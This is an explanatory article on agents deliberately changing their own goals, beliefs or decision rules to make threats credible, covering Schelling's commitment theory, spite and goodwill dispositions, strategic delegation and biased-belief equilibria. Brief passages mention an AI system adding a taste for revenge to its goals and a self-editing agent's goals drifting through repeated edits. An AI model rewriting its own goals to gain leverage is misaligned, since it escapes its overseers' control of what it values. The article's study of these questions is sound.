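# Rewriting one's own beliefs and dispositions under threat

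## Why threats fail, and how changing oneself can help

An agent modifies itself under threat when it deliberately changes its own goals, beliefs or way of deciding because other agents will treat it differently once they notice. The agent may be a person, a state or a computer program. Most of these changes look harmful, such as becoming more vengeful or suspicious than the agent's interests seem to call for, but the agent does better because others then leave it alone or offer it more. The idea grew out of game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose, and especially from work on bargaining and nuclear deterrence in the 1950s. Philosophers later treated it as a puzzle about rationality. It also concerns AI researchers, including the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who described a system that adds a wish for revenge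 to its goals to ward off attack.

### A threat that fails

A small made-up game shows the problem. A challenger decides whether to attack a defender. If the challenger attacks, the defender either yields or retaliates. The numbers, called payoffs, measure how much each side values each outcome.

| Outcome | Challenger | Defender (original payoffs) | Defender with a taste for revenge worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
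| Challenger stays out | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Challenger attacks, defender yields | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Challenger attacks, defender retaliates | −4 | 0 | 3 |

The defender wants to threaten retaliation against any attack. The challenger can judge this threat by reasoning backward from the end of the game. Once an attack has happened, the defender gets 2 from yielding and 0 from retaliating, so it will yield. The challenger foresees this and attacks, since attacking will give it 3 and not attacking would give it 0. The threat fails, even though retaliation would hurt the challenger badly, because the challenger knows it would hurt the defender too.

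Now suppose the defender acquires a taste for revenge, so that retaliating brings it a satisfaction worth 3, and the challenger can see this. If attacked, the defender would get 3 from retaliating and only 2 from not retaliating, so it would retaliate. The challenger would lose 4 by attacking, so it stays out, and the defender keeps its 5 without having to retaliate. Judged by its original payoffs, which represent its interests before the change, the defender has gained 3. Any taste for revenge worth more than 2 would deter the challenger, but a weaker one would have no effect.

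A threat here means a declared intention to harm another party unless it complies, where carrying it out would also leave the threatener worse off. It is credible if the other party has reason to expect the threatener to go through with it. The economist Roger Myerson points out in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009) that if a threat is valuable only for its influence on the other player's choice, there is no general reason to expect the threatener to want to carry it out once that choice has been made.

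Early definitions in game theory did not rule out empty threats. A player's best reply is the strategy that serves it best, given what it expects the other player to do. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. The original game has two such equilibria. In the first, the challenger attacks and the defender yields. In the second, the defender plans to retaliate and the challenger stays out. The plan counts as a best reply because it does the defender no harm so long as the challenger never attacks. In 1965 Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard, subgame perfection, which requires a strategy to be a best reply at every point the game could reach, even those it never does. That standard rules out the second equilibrium. The taste for revenge restores it, because the defender would then choose to retaliate if attacked.

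### Schelling's theory of commitment

Selten's refinement owed much to the American economist Thomas Schelling, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005). In his short memoir *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled finding his central idea as a graduate student and then seeing it at work for five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations. He called it commitment, meaning a step that removes a later option, or makes it less attractive, in order to influence someone else. Schelling wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that, paradoxically, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

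His example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, so he wouldn't believe a claim that $16,000 is the limit. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would rather walk away. The bet makes $16,000 his actual limit, so he can state it truthfully, and the seller can either accept that price or keep the house.

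The same passage also considers a buyer who likes the house because it is near his business. He could lower its value to him by moving the business, which would be as convincing as the bet, but he would be no better off than if he had paid the full price. The bet works because it changes what he will do without damaging what he cares about, provided the seller gives in. However, the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. One attraction of changing oneself instead of signing a contract is that there is nobody to pay off.

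Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) uses payoff tables to show that a self-imposed penalty must outweigh the gain from backing down; a smaller one only hurts the player who imposes it. In the challenger's game the gain from backing down is 2, so a contract that fined the defender more than 2 for yielding would have the same effect as the taste for revenge. Schelling mentions that England once severely punished people for buying off pirates who raided the coast. The law was harsh on the victims, but it gave pirates less reason to expect payment.

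Schelling also distinguished warnings, where the speaker would want to do what he says anyway, from threats, where he would not. Telling a trespasser that you will call the police is a warning, while telling him that you will shoot is a threat. By this definition, the vengeful defender is giving a warning, because it has changed its own incentives and only has to tell the challenger about them.

A defender can deter an attack without being certain to retaliate. If it retaliates with probability q, an attack is worth 3(1 − q) − 4q to the challenger, which is negative once q exceeds 3/7. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that a defender might stop near such a threshold because it may not know whether its opponent will attack regardless. If the opponent will, a higher chance of retaliation only increases the defender's expected loss. Against an attacker it cannot deter, a defender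 that retaliates half the time loses 1 on average, while one that always retaliates loses 2.

### The uses of seeming irrational

Burning bridges and making enforceable bets don't change the bargainer's mind, but Schelling saw that mental defects could also help a bargainer. He remarked in 1956 that a man who says he will stab himself on the porch unless given $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. In his 1960 book he reported hearing that patients in mental hospitals seem to cultivate a careless attitude to injury, or an inability to hear what attendants tell them, and that this makes them hard to discipline. He concluded that it "may be perfectly rational to wish oneself not altogether rational". In 1959 his colleague Daniel Ellsberg gave a public lecture on the political uses of madness, an early statement of what people later called the madman theory.

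Schelling discusses this more fully in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military coercion. He retells an episode from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a bomb-maker walks safely past the London police with nitroglycerin on his body and a hand on the detonator. The bomb-maker explains that he is protected by the police's belief that he would use the explosive, not by the explosive alone. People also seldom bother to threaten someone who may not understand the threat. Schelling's real-life example is Mohammad Mossadegh, the Iranian prime minister of the early 1950s, who wept in meetings and left British and American diplomats unsure whether he understood their threats at all.

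Yet Schelling did not recommend madness to governments. Character is hard to change, he wrote, and "becoming fanatic or impetuous would be a high price to pay" for convincing threats. He preferred that the United States change its options rather than its character, by getting into positions where it could not help reacting. He based this preference on the difficulty and drawbacks of changing character, which may differ between agents.

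### Deterrence and compellence

The defender in the game wants the challenger to refrain from something. Schelling called this deterrence, and he coined the word compellence for making an opponent do something, such as give back what it has already taken. Deterrence allows the threatener to prepare and then wait, while compellence requires him to act first, set a deadline and decide how far the opponent should go. A general can deter an advance by burning the bridge behind his own troops, but to force a retreat he must set the grass on fire and let the wind carry it towards the enemy.

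A vengeful temperament seems better suited to deterrence than to compellence. In deterrence it can go unused indefinitely, and Schelling observed in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the power to hurt works best "when held in reserve". Compellence gives it more chances to do damage, because the threatener often has to start the punishment and continue it until the other side complies.

Both depend on an assurance as well as a threat, so hostility is useful only if it is conditional on what the other side does. "One more step and I shoot" does not deter someone who expects to be shot for standing still. If the defender came to enjoy hurting the challenger in all circumstances, the challenger would get −4 for staying out too, and would have nothing to lose by attacking.

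### Four things an agent can change

The defender can reach the same result, a believable readiness to retaliate, by four routes.

An agent can change its options. Schelling's example is Chiang Kai-shek, who moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, an island close to the Chinese mainland, from which evacuation under fire would have been extremely difficult. After that, the garrison had to fight if attacked, almost regardless of its goals and opinions.

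An agent can change its goals, for example by acquiring a taste for revenge. Institutions do something similar when they delegate. The Royal Swedish Academy gives the example of elected politicians who hand monetary policy to a central banker whose preferences differ from their own. The politicians may get better results because firms and unions set prices and wages based on what they expect that banker to do.

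The defender can change its beliefs. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it assigns before seeing the evidence, and its prior and goals together determine its best reply. Suppose the defender comes to believe that if it yields, the challenger may return and reduce its payoff by a further 4. If it puts the chance of this above one half, it expects less from yielding than the 0 it would get from retaliating, so it will retaliate. A challenger who can see this belief stays out, even if the belief is false.

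Suspicion can just as easily backfire. In a game Myerson uses, two players each choose to be friendly or aggressive. They get 50 each if both are friendly and 20 each if both are aggressive. If they differ, the aggressive player gets 40 and the friendly one gets 0. A player does best to be friendly if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to be friendly. If it lowers its own estimate to one half, it turns aggressive. The other player sees this and does best to turn aggressive too, so each gets 20 when it could have had 50.

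Finally, the agent can change its decision rule, the procedure that leads from goals and beliefs to action. The original defender chooses, at each moment, whatever is best from then on. It could instead follow the policy that would have been best to hold from the start. A policy of yielding brings 2 and a visible policy of retaliating brings 5, so a defender following this rule retaliates, although it takes no pleasure in doing so. If a challenger is known in advance to attack whatever happens, the best policy is to yield, so this defender yields, while one with a taste for revenge still strikes back. People disagree about whether it makes sense to follow such a policy after the threat has failed. The philosopher Derek Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and coconuts, or rational irrationality*, held that it can be rational to acquire a disposition, a lasting tendency to act in a certain way, and still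 irrational to act on it.

### Real change and pretence

Pretending to be vengeful would be better than becoming vengeful if the two were equally convincing. In the challenger's game, a successful bluff earns the defender 5, just as real vengefulness does. If the bluff fails, the defender can still yield and get 2, while a truly vengeful defender would retaliate and get 0.

So real change is worthwhile only if it is more convincing than a bluff. Schelling thought it often would be, because true things are easier to prove than false ones. In 1956 he wrote that pretending to a thirst for revenge is an option "most readily available to the truly revengeful". The advantage may need to be large. If a bluff works half the time, the defender gets 3.5 on average, and real vengefulness must work more than 70 per cent of the time to beat that.

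The same reasoning applies to an agent who is threatened. Schelling advised such a person to seem too stubborn to heed the threat or unable to understand it, and added that genuine stubbornness or disbelief might be best. The threatener has to see this before he commits himself, because after that the target's disbelief only ensures that both sides suffer.

### When a more hostile self does better

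Under what conditions does becoming more hostile or more suspicious leave an agent better off than staying unmodified, as measured by its original payoffs? The comparison must include how others respond to whatever they can observe of the change.

An unmodified agent with accurate beliefs already makes its best reply to whatever the others do. If their behaviour stayed the same, no change to its goals or beliefs could raise its payoff by its original goals, and many would lower it. A change therefore helps only if it leads the others to act differently, and the resulting gain must outweigh any loss from the agent's own altered behaviour. In the challenger's game, a defender that takes revenge after an attack gets 0 instead of 2. If the prospect of revenge keeps the challenger out, the defender gets 5, a net gain of 3. If the challenger cannot see the change, it attacks anyway and the defender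 loses 2.

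## Changing what one wants: spite, revenge and their effect on an opponent

The defender in the challenger's game did better once it wanted revenge, but that game is a single invented example. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) proved in *What to maximize if you must* that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's goals, some amount of the distortion makes the player better off by its original payoffs. In many games the useful distortion is kindness rather than spite.

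In the three economists' model, each player pursues its original payoff plus an extra term, called a disposition. A single number sets the disposition's strength and direction, and zero leaves the player unmodified. For example, if the extra term is the opponent's payoff multiplied by a weight t, a positive t is goodwill and a negative t is spite. The players see each other's goals and play a Nash equilibrium of the game those goals create. A disposition is "unilaterally beneficial" if, against an unmodified opponent, some nonzero strength gives the player a higher original payoff than zero does.

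### Why a small distortion costs almost nothing

A slight disposition changes the player's original payoff in two ways. The player's own action shifts, which is the direct effect, and the opponent's action shifts in reply, which is the indirect effect. For a very small disposition,

change in payoff = (a × change in own action) + (b × change in opponent's action)

where a is how much the player's payoff rises for each unit it adds to its own action, and b is how much it rises for each unit the opponent adds.

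An unmodified player already makes its best reply, so if payoffs are smooth, a is zero and a small change in its action barely lowers its payoff. The opponent chose its action to suit itself, and the player would usually prefer that action to be higher or lower, so b is usually not zero. The opponent's best reply also usually changes when the player's action does, so the indirect effect is normally not zero either. If it is positive, a little of the disposition helps the player, and if it is negative, a little of the opposite disposition helps. Slight altruism therefore harms the player in games where slight spite helps.

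"Almost every" here means that, within a family of games and dispositions described by finitely many numbers, the exceptions have measure zero, so a game drawn at random has probability zero of being one. Heifetz and colleagues also proved a version for all sufficiently smooth payoffs and dispositions.

Important exceptions include situations in which the other party's actions make no difference to the player, and pure conflict, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. In pure conflict, the opponent has already picked the action that is worst for the player, so b is zero too. Large distortions also fail, because an opponent who always replies as harshly as possible will never leave the player with more than it could have secured with its original goals. Changing one's goals to influence an opponent can work only if the two sides share some interest, such as avoiding a fight.

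### Two parties drawing on one resource

Suppose two parties, A and B, fish the same lake. A takes an amount s_A and B takes s_B, and each unit is worth less the more they take together. A's payoff is s_A(1 − s_A − s_B), and B's is s_B(1 − s_A − s_B). Each party maximises its own payoff plus t times the other's, so A's best take is

s_A = (1 − (1 + t)s_B)/2

and B's follows the same formula with its own weight. If both weights are zero, each party takes 1/3 and gets 1/9.

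Now suppose only A adopts a slight spite, t = −0.1, and B can see it. A takes about 0.355 instead of 0.333. If B had stayed at 0.333, A would have lost about 0.0005. But B now finds fishing less worthwhile and cuts its take to about 0.323, which gains A about 0.0038, roughly eight times the direct loss.

The ratio of indirect gain to direct loss gets worse as A's spite grows, because the direct loss rises with the square of the change in the amount A takes. At t = −1, the direct loss is 1/36 and the indirect gain is 1/24. A's payoff against an unmodified B is (1 − t)/(3 − t)², which peaks at t = −1, where A gets 1/8 and B gets 1/16. At t = −3, A gets 1/9, the same as with no spite, and any stronger spite leaves it with less.

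A's best weight is t = −1, which makes A care only about the difference between the two payoffs. A's best take is then 1/2 whatever B does, and B's best response is to take 1/4. A would reach the same result if it could take its share first and irrevocably.

B can edit itself too, and this changes the results considerably.

| Weights (A, B) | A takes | B takes | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
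| 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| −1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| −1/3, −1/3 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/32 | 3/32 |
| −1, −1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

If both choose their weights and end up with the same one, it will be −1/3, and neither can gain by choosing a different weight. Each then gets a payoff of 3/32, about 16 per cent less than if neither had changed. If both adopt the weight that would be best if only one of them changed, their combined catch is the most the lake can bear, and each gets a payoff of zero.

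Outcomes can also be lopsided. Against an opponent whose weight is −1, the best weight is 0, because that opponent takes 1/2 regardless and cannot be influenced. So when one side has a weight of −1 and the other has 0, neither wants to change its weight, and the side at 0 gets half as much as the other.

The gains are smaller where the parties interfere less with each other. Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, works through a fishing game in which each party's effort affects the other's returns only half as strongly. Two unmodified parties get 16 each. A party with a weight of −1/2 gets about 16.02 against an unmodified opponent, whose payoff drops to about 14.98. The opponent loses about forty times as much as the spiteful party gains.

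### When goodwill pays instead

Two shops sell similar goods, and when one raises its price, some of its customers go to the other. If the shops charge p_A and p_B, A's payoff is p_A(1 − p_A + p_B/2), and B's is the same with the prices swapped. When neither shop has changed what it wants, each charges 2/3 and gets 4/9 (about 0.444).

Spite backfires here. If A adopts a weight of −1, it cuts its price to 1/2 to take customers from B. B responds by cutting its own price to 5/8, and A's payoff drops to about 0.406. Goodwill does better, because a shop that cares a little about its rival charges more so that some customers go to the rival. The rival then raises its own price, and some of those customers come back.

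If only A can change its weight, its best choice is 5/19, or about 0.26. A then gets about 0.446 and B about 0.460, so A gains less from the change than B does. If both can choose their weights, each settles on 1/3, charges 3/4 and gets 15/32, or about 0.469. Both shops are therefore better off with self-modification, unlike the two fishing parties, which it left worse off.

Economists call actions strategic substitutes if one side's best reply to the other doing more is to do less, as with fishing in the lake. They call them strategic complements if the best reply is to do more, as with the shops' prices.

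Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel showed in *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007) how to find the useful direction in a symmetric game, meaning one in which both players face the same options and payoffs. It depends on the signs of three effects:

- whether the disposition makes the agent do more or less;
- whether the opponent does more or less when the agent does more;
- whether the agent gains or loses when the opponent does more.

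Each "more" or "gains" counts as a plus, and each "less" or "loses" as a minus. If the product of the signs is positive, some of the disposition benefits A, and if it is negative, some of the opposite disposition does. In the lake, spite makes A take more (plus), B responds by taking less (minus), and A loses when B takes more (minus), so some spite benefits A. In the pricing game, goodwill gives three pluses, so some goodwill benefits A.

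The rule for spite and goodwill is even simpler, because only the direction of the opponent's reaction matters. If doing more helps the other side, goodwill makes an agent do more, and by symmetry the agent gains when the other side does more. If doing more hurts the other side, goodwill makes the agent do less, and the agent gains when the other side does less. Goodwill therefore benefits the agent in both cases if the opponent moves in the same direction, and spite does if the opponent moves in the opposite direction. Alger reports the general result, which she proved with Jörgen Weibull, that a stable weight on the other's payoff must be negative with strategic substitutes (where one side does less when the other does more) and positive with strategic complements (where it does more).

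In the earlier examples, the challenger backs off from a vengeful defender, whereas aggression provokes aggression in Myerson's game of friendly and aggressive players. An agent deciding whether to become more hostile therefore needs to know whether its opponent will back off or hit back.

### Where the result stops

The derivation depends on small changes in behaviour, so it applies to actions that can vary continuously, such as a price or an amount of fish. It does not cover a choice between yielding and retaliating, as in the challenger's game, where a taste for revenge had no effect until it passed a threshold.

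Large distortions of what one wants can be advantageous in games with few options. One example is a contest discussed in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018), in which each of two parties fights or gives way. If both fight, they get −1 each, and if both give way, they get 2 each. If only one fights, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Two unmodified parties each fight two-thirds of the time and get an average of 2/3. A bully that always wants to fight gets 4 against an unmodified opponent, who sees what it is facing and gives way, but two bullies get −1 each.

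The proof also requires that equilibria do not jump when goals change slightly. Repeated games between the same parties usually have a great many equilibria, so the effect of a small disposition depends on which one the players end up in. This seriously limits how well the result applies to threats, many of which arise in long relationships. The main theorem also assumes that players see each other's goals perfectly, although Heifetz and colleagues give an example in which dispositions survive when players see them with some error.

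DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, question a different assumption, that the opponent always makes its best reply. An opponent could instead commit to a fixed action and ignore the change. Suppose B goes on taking 1/3 of the lake however A changes. An A with a weight of −1 still takes 1/2, but now gets only 1/12, less than the 1/9 it had before. B also does worse than if it had backed down, getting 1/18 instead of 1/16, so ignoring the change benefits B only if A foresees it and stays unmodified.

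Once DiGiovanni and colleagues allow such fixed actions, spiteful or altruistic agents are no longer the only stable outcome. If agents are penalised even slightly more for working out a best reply than for playing a fixed action, the only stable strategy in a single game is to play the original equilibrium action every time. When agents face several games, a separate rule for each game carries a larger penalty than one general attitude. In simulations with two games, populations again settled on spite or goodwill, but the researchers had set the penalty for separate rules just high enough to produce this result in nearly every run. The simulations show that such a penalty could sustain spite, but not that real agents face one so large.

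### Inherited tastes and hired managers

Economists developed this mathematics to answer two questions, neither of which was about agents that edit themselves. One was why people have tastes such as spite, generosity and vengefulness. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed in 1992 what became known as the indirect evolutionary approach. As *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) puts it, "preferences shape behavior, behavior determines fitness", and fitness governs which preferences spread. Individuals inherit or copy their tastes rather than choosing them, and act on them as best they can, but only the material results determine their fitness. For an agent that edits itself, the original payoffs correspond to fitness, and the disposition it adopts corresponds to an inherited taste.

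Revenge was an early application. Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, asked why anyone would harm an aggressor when it is too late to prevent the damage. He answered that individuals with an urge to retaliate may be more successful overall.

The second half of Heifetz and colleagues' theorem concerns two large populations whose members meet at random, and in which types with higher payoffs grow at the expense of the others. Under any regular process of this kind, the populations will not settle into consisting only of unmodified players, because players with a small distortion in the right direction would do better and spread.

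It is harder to say where the populations do settle. For the family of games that includes both the lake and the shops, earlier work had found a single evolutionarily stable weight, −b/(2 + b), where b measures how much one side's action reduces the return on the other's. This gives −1/3 for the lake, where b is 1, and 1/3 for the shops, where b is −1/2. A weight is evolutionarily stable if a population already at that weight resists small numbers of newcomers with a different one. In the companion paper, Heifetz and colleagues prove that a population starting from any broad mixture of weights will reach the stable weight, but only for weaker interactions, with b between −1/2 and 2/5.

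A population can settle with more than one type in it. In the contest between fighting and giving way, bullies do well while they are rare, but as they spread they meet one another more often. Alger and Weibull describe a stable mixture in which 10 in 13 are bullies and the rest are unmodified. Both types then average a payoff of 2/13, less than a quarter of the 2/3 that everyone got before the first bully appeared.

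These outcomes also depend on which tastes can arise. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya allowed every possible taste in games with finitely many options and visible preferences. They found that a stable population must be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would give its members more if everyone adopted it. Invaders can enter an inefficient population by treating the residents as the residents treat each other, while cooperating among themselves. The weight of −1/3 in the lake example is inefficient, and it is stable only against agents that put some other weight on the opponent's payoff. DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that invaders who must recognise each other need a more complicated strategy, and that the disadvantages of this complexity could keep them out.

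The usual models match individuals at random, so nobody can avoid a spiteful partner. If agents can choose their partners, their preferences affect whom they meet as well as how they play, and *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* finds that neither selfish nor efficient preferences are sure to win. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) points out that the standard results also hold up poorly against mimics, who display preferences they do not have.

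The other question was why owners do not always tell their managers to maximise profit. Schelling had remarked in 1960 that extortionists use thugs and sadists to collect their money because such people make the threat believable. The theory of strategic delegation extends this idea to hiring in general. An owner appoints someone with different goals, rivals respond to the appointee, and the owner receives the payoff, still measured by the owner's own goals. On this reading, the disposition belongs to the delegate. Heifetz and colleagues point out that, by their theorem, some delegate with different preferences would serve the owner better than one with the same preferences in almost every strategic interaction.

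The lake and the shops are standard models of business competition under other names. The lake's formula also describes two firms that produce the same good at no cost and sell it at a price that falls as total output rises. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, found that when firms compete in quantities, owners reward managers for extra output by more than the profit it brings, while owners of firms that sell differentiated goods and compete on price reward it by less than that profit. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, found that delegation makes quantity competition fiercer and price competition more like collusion. Likewise, the fishing parties together take 3/4 of the lake instead of 2/3, and the shops each charge 3/4 instead of 2/3.

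*The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation* (Miller and Pazgal, 2001) shows that if owners have enough control over their managers' goals, the outcome is the same whether the managers set prices or quantities. Suppose each shop's manager decides how much to sell and lets the price adjust. Quantities are strategic substitutes, so the owners now want some spite, and they settle on a weight of −1/5 instead of 1/3. The price is still 3/4, and each shop still gets 15/32. Since the market and the owners' interests are the same in both cases, whether an owner wants a friendly or a hostile manager depends only on what the managers control.

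Delegates can also be software. According to *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026), Kolumbus and Nisan showed that a person who delegates to a learning program can gain by misreporting their preferences to it. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that experiments suggest handing decisions to an autonomous agent works as a commitment.

### What carries over to an agent that edits itself

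The central derivation compares one player's original payoff with and without a disposition while the opponent stays as it was. A self-modifying agent has to make exactly this comparison, and the derivation doesn't depend on evolution or an employer. The rule for which direction of change is useful and the finding that two fishing parties who both choose their weights end up worse off also apply to such an agent.

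The claims about what spreads through a population do not apply to an agent that edits itself. Evolution produces many variants and keeps those that do well, so it can move in a useful direction without anyone understanding the game. A self-editing agent has to work out the direction beforehand, and a mistake can lower its payoff. The spite that raised A's payoff from 1/9 to 1/8 at the lake would have cut it from 0.444 to 0.406 in the shop. However, the agent can also make changes that are difficult for evolution. It can tailor its goals to one particular opponent, go straight to −1 if it expects that opponent to stay unmodified, and jump over a threshold that no small change would cross.

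The most important difference is whether the result is still judged by the original standard. In the evolutionary models that standard is fitness, whatever an individual comes to want. An owner who hires a ruthless manager still wants profit and may be able to dismiss the manager. An agent that has edited its own goals no longer judges the result by the old ones, and nobody else will unless the agent arranged for this in advance.

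In the lake example, A can lose the benefit of its first edit by making further ones. Suppose A adopts a weight of −1, can still edit itself, and judges further edits by its new goal, which is the difference between its payoff and B's. That difference is 1/8 − 1/16 = 1/16 at a weight of −1 and 1/9 − 1/36 = 1/12 at −3, so A now prefers −3. Measured by its original goal, A's payoff falls back to 1/9, where it was before the first edit, while B's falls from 1/16 to 1/36. If A chooses again using its newest goal, it moves to −7, and its payoff by the original measure falls to 0.08. To keep the benefit of the first edit, A has to block later ones or keep judging them by its original payoffs.

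## Changing what one believes: when suspicion pays and when optimism does

An agent can also influence an opponent by changing its own beliefs without changing its goals. Game theorists usually treat false beliefs as mistakes that experience will correct. In *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, Heller and Winter (2020) asked when a false belief might last because it benefits its holder. They found that useful false beliefs are usually optimistic, even in games where they make the holder tougher. Suspicion helps in a narrower class of games, but that class includes relying on an unreliable alarm to guard against an attack.

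### False beliefs that no one would gain by changing

Heller and Winter define their equilibrium in three steps. First, each player has a rule that converts what the opponent really does into what the player believes the opponent does. The rule can exaggerate or shrink a change in the opponent's behaviour, but it has to get the direction right. An accurate player's rule changes nothing. Second, each player makes its best reply to what it believes the other is doing. Third, Heller and Winter ask whether either player would have earned a higher real payoff under a different rule, given that the opponent could respond. If neither would, the pair of rules and the resulting play form a biased-belief equilibrium.

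Another condition excludes cases where an opponent punishes a change it cannot perceive. Without both this condition and the one about direction, the theory would predict very little, because in large classes of games it would allow almost any outcome that gives each player a certain minimum.

Their first example uses the same formula as the lake. If A becomes convinced that B will take nothing, it takes 1/2, because its best take is half of whatever it thinks B will leave. A took the same amount with a spite weight of −1, so B again cuts its own take to 1/4. A gets 1/8, which is less than the 1/4 it expected but more than the 1/9 it would have got with accurate beliefs.

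In the lake example, putting a weight t on B's payoff changes A's behaviour in the same way as believing B takes (1 + t) times what it really takes. The weight of −1/3 that both parties settled on is therefore equivalent to underestimating the other's take by a third. If both make that error, neither would gain by believing anything else. The same conversion works for the two shops, where a goodwill weight of 1/3 is equivalent to believing the rival's price is a third higher than it is.

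### Toughness from optimism

Both of these errors are optimistic. The fishing party underestimates its rival's catch, and the shop overestimates its rival's price. Heller and Winter call this wishful thinking, meaning that a player believes the opponent's action is better for the player than it really is. They prove that beliefs in a biased-belief equilibrium are wishful both with strategic substitutes, like catches from the lake, and with strategic complements, like the shops' prices. The only exceptions are players already at the limit of what they can do.

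This is because the belief changes what the player does, and the opponent then responds to that change. At the lake, A thinks B is taking little, so A takes more, and B responds by taking less. In the shops, A thinks B's price is high, so A raises its own, and B responds by raising its price. In both cases, B moves towards what A mistakenly believed it was already doing.

At the lake, the party that takes half expects no competition, while a suspicious party expects its rival to take a lot and leaves more for it. This is surprising because toughness seems to go with suspicion. Similarly, in the contest between fighting and giving way, a party that expects the other to fight will give way. A party that is sure the other will give way will fight, and an opponent with accurate beliefs will give way to it as it would to a bully. Schelling's advice that genuine disbelief may be the best protection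 against a threat relies on the same optimism. If both sides are sure that the other will give way, they fight.

Greater shared optimism raises both firms' profits when they compete on price and lowers them when they compete on quantity. The more optimistic firm earns less than its rival under price competition but more under quantity competition.

Someone who is optimistic about an opponent's present behaviour can also respond harshly if that behaviour worsens. Heller and Winter describe two firms at opposite ends of a street, whose customers consider both price and distance. With accurate beliefs, each firm charges 1 and earns 1/2. In one biased-belief equilibrium, each charges 2 while believing that the other charges 3, and earns 1. If the rival cuts its price, the firm perceives a cut twice as large and matches the real one. A rival that cuts its price to 1.5 therefore earns only 0.75.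 The firm's misperception has the same effect as a credible threat of a price war, without the firm making one.

A rigid belief can also protect an agent. In the lake example, two accurate and attentive parties are not in equilibrium, because either could gain by becoming convinced that the other will take nothing. But if each is certain that the other will take 1/3, and ignores any sign to the contrary, neither can gain by changing its beliefs. Heller and Winter show that such beliefs can support any Nash equilibrium. They also find that every game has an equilibrium in which one player is stubborn and the other accurate. In the lake example, one such equilibrium gives A 1/8 and B 1/16.

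### Where pessimism helps, and where no belief does

Pessimism helps when the two sides react in opposite ways, with one doing more when its opponent does more and the other doing less when its opponent does more. In Heller and Winter's example, two players each show heads or tails with a coin. If the coins match, player 1 gains 1 and player 2 loses 1. If they differ, player 1 loses 1 and player 2 gains 1. Each player also receives 3 whenever the other shows heads. With accurate beliefs, both show heads half the time and earn 1.5 on average.

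In one biased-belief equilibrium, both players always show heads, giving player 1 a payoff of 4 and player 2 a payoff of 2. Each believes that the other shows heads only half the time, which makes each indifferent between heads and tails and so willing to show heads. If player 2 began showing tails, player 1 would notice and switch to tails as well, leaving player 2 worse off. Both players do better than before because each underestimates how generous the other is.

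In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, players gain nothing by adopting false beliefs, just as they gain nothing by changing their goals. A player that got less than its ordinary equilibrium payoff could always recover it by returning to accurate beliefs, so neither player can push the other below that level.

They also make no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. Since defecting is the best reply to every belief about the opponent, no false belief will make a player cooperate. A change of goals could, for example if the player came to dislike cheating a cooperator strongly enough. Changing beliefs therefore affects behaviour in fewer situations than changing goals does, because a belief about the opponent matters only when the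 best action depends on what the opponent does.

Heller and Winter find a way around this if the players can also withdraw. Suppose both get 10 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 11 and the other gets 0, and if either withdraws, both get 0. Each player mistakes the other's cooperation for withdrawal but recognises defection correctly. Each therefore expects 0 whatever it does and is willing to cooperate, so both get 10. If one player defects instead, the other recognises this and defects too, so the first gets only 1.

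### An alarm that pays to believe

Deterrence is often a game in which pessimism helps. A defender is more willing to retaliate when an attack is likely, while an attacker is less willing to attack when retaliation is likely, so the two react in opposite directions. A made-up example shows how suspicion can help the defender.

In each period, an attacker decides whether to launch a secret attack. The defender has a sensor that goes off in 90 per cent of attacks and 10 per cent of quiet periods, and must decide whether to retaliate before learning whether an attack occurred. The attacker loses 10 if the defender retaliates, whether or not it attacked.

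| | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, no retaliation | −6 | 3 |
| Attack, retaliation | −4 | −10 |
| No attack, retaliation by mistake | −2 | −10 |
| No attack, no retaliation | 0 | 0 |

Suppose first that both sides have accurate beliefs. Retaliating raises the defender's payoff by 2 if the alarm is real and lowers it by 2 if the alarm is false, so the defender retaliates only if the alarm is at least as likely to be real as false. This holds when attacks come in at least 10 per cent of periods, because real and false alarms are equally common at 10 per cent (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1).

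Neither side can settle on a fixed action. If the defender answered every alarm, the attacker would stop attacking, and the defender would then know that every alarm was false and stop answering. If the defender answered none, the attacker would attack every time. They reach equilibrium when each makes the other indifferent between its two options. If the defender answers a share r of alarms, the attacker gets 3 − 11.7r on average from attacking and −r from staying quiet. These are equal when r is about 28 per cent. Attacks come in 10 per cent of periods, and the defender loses 0.6 per period on average.

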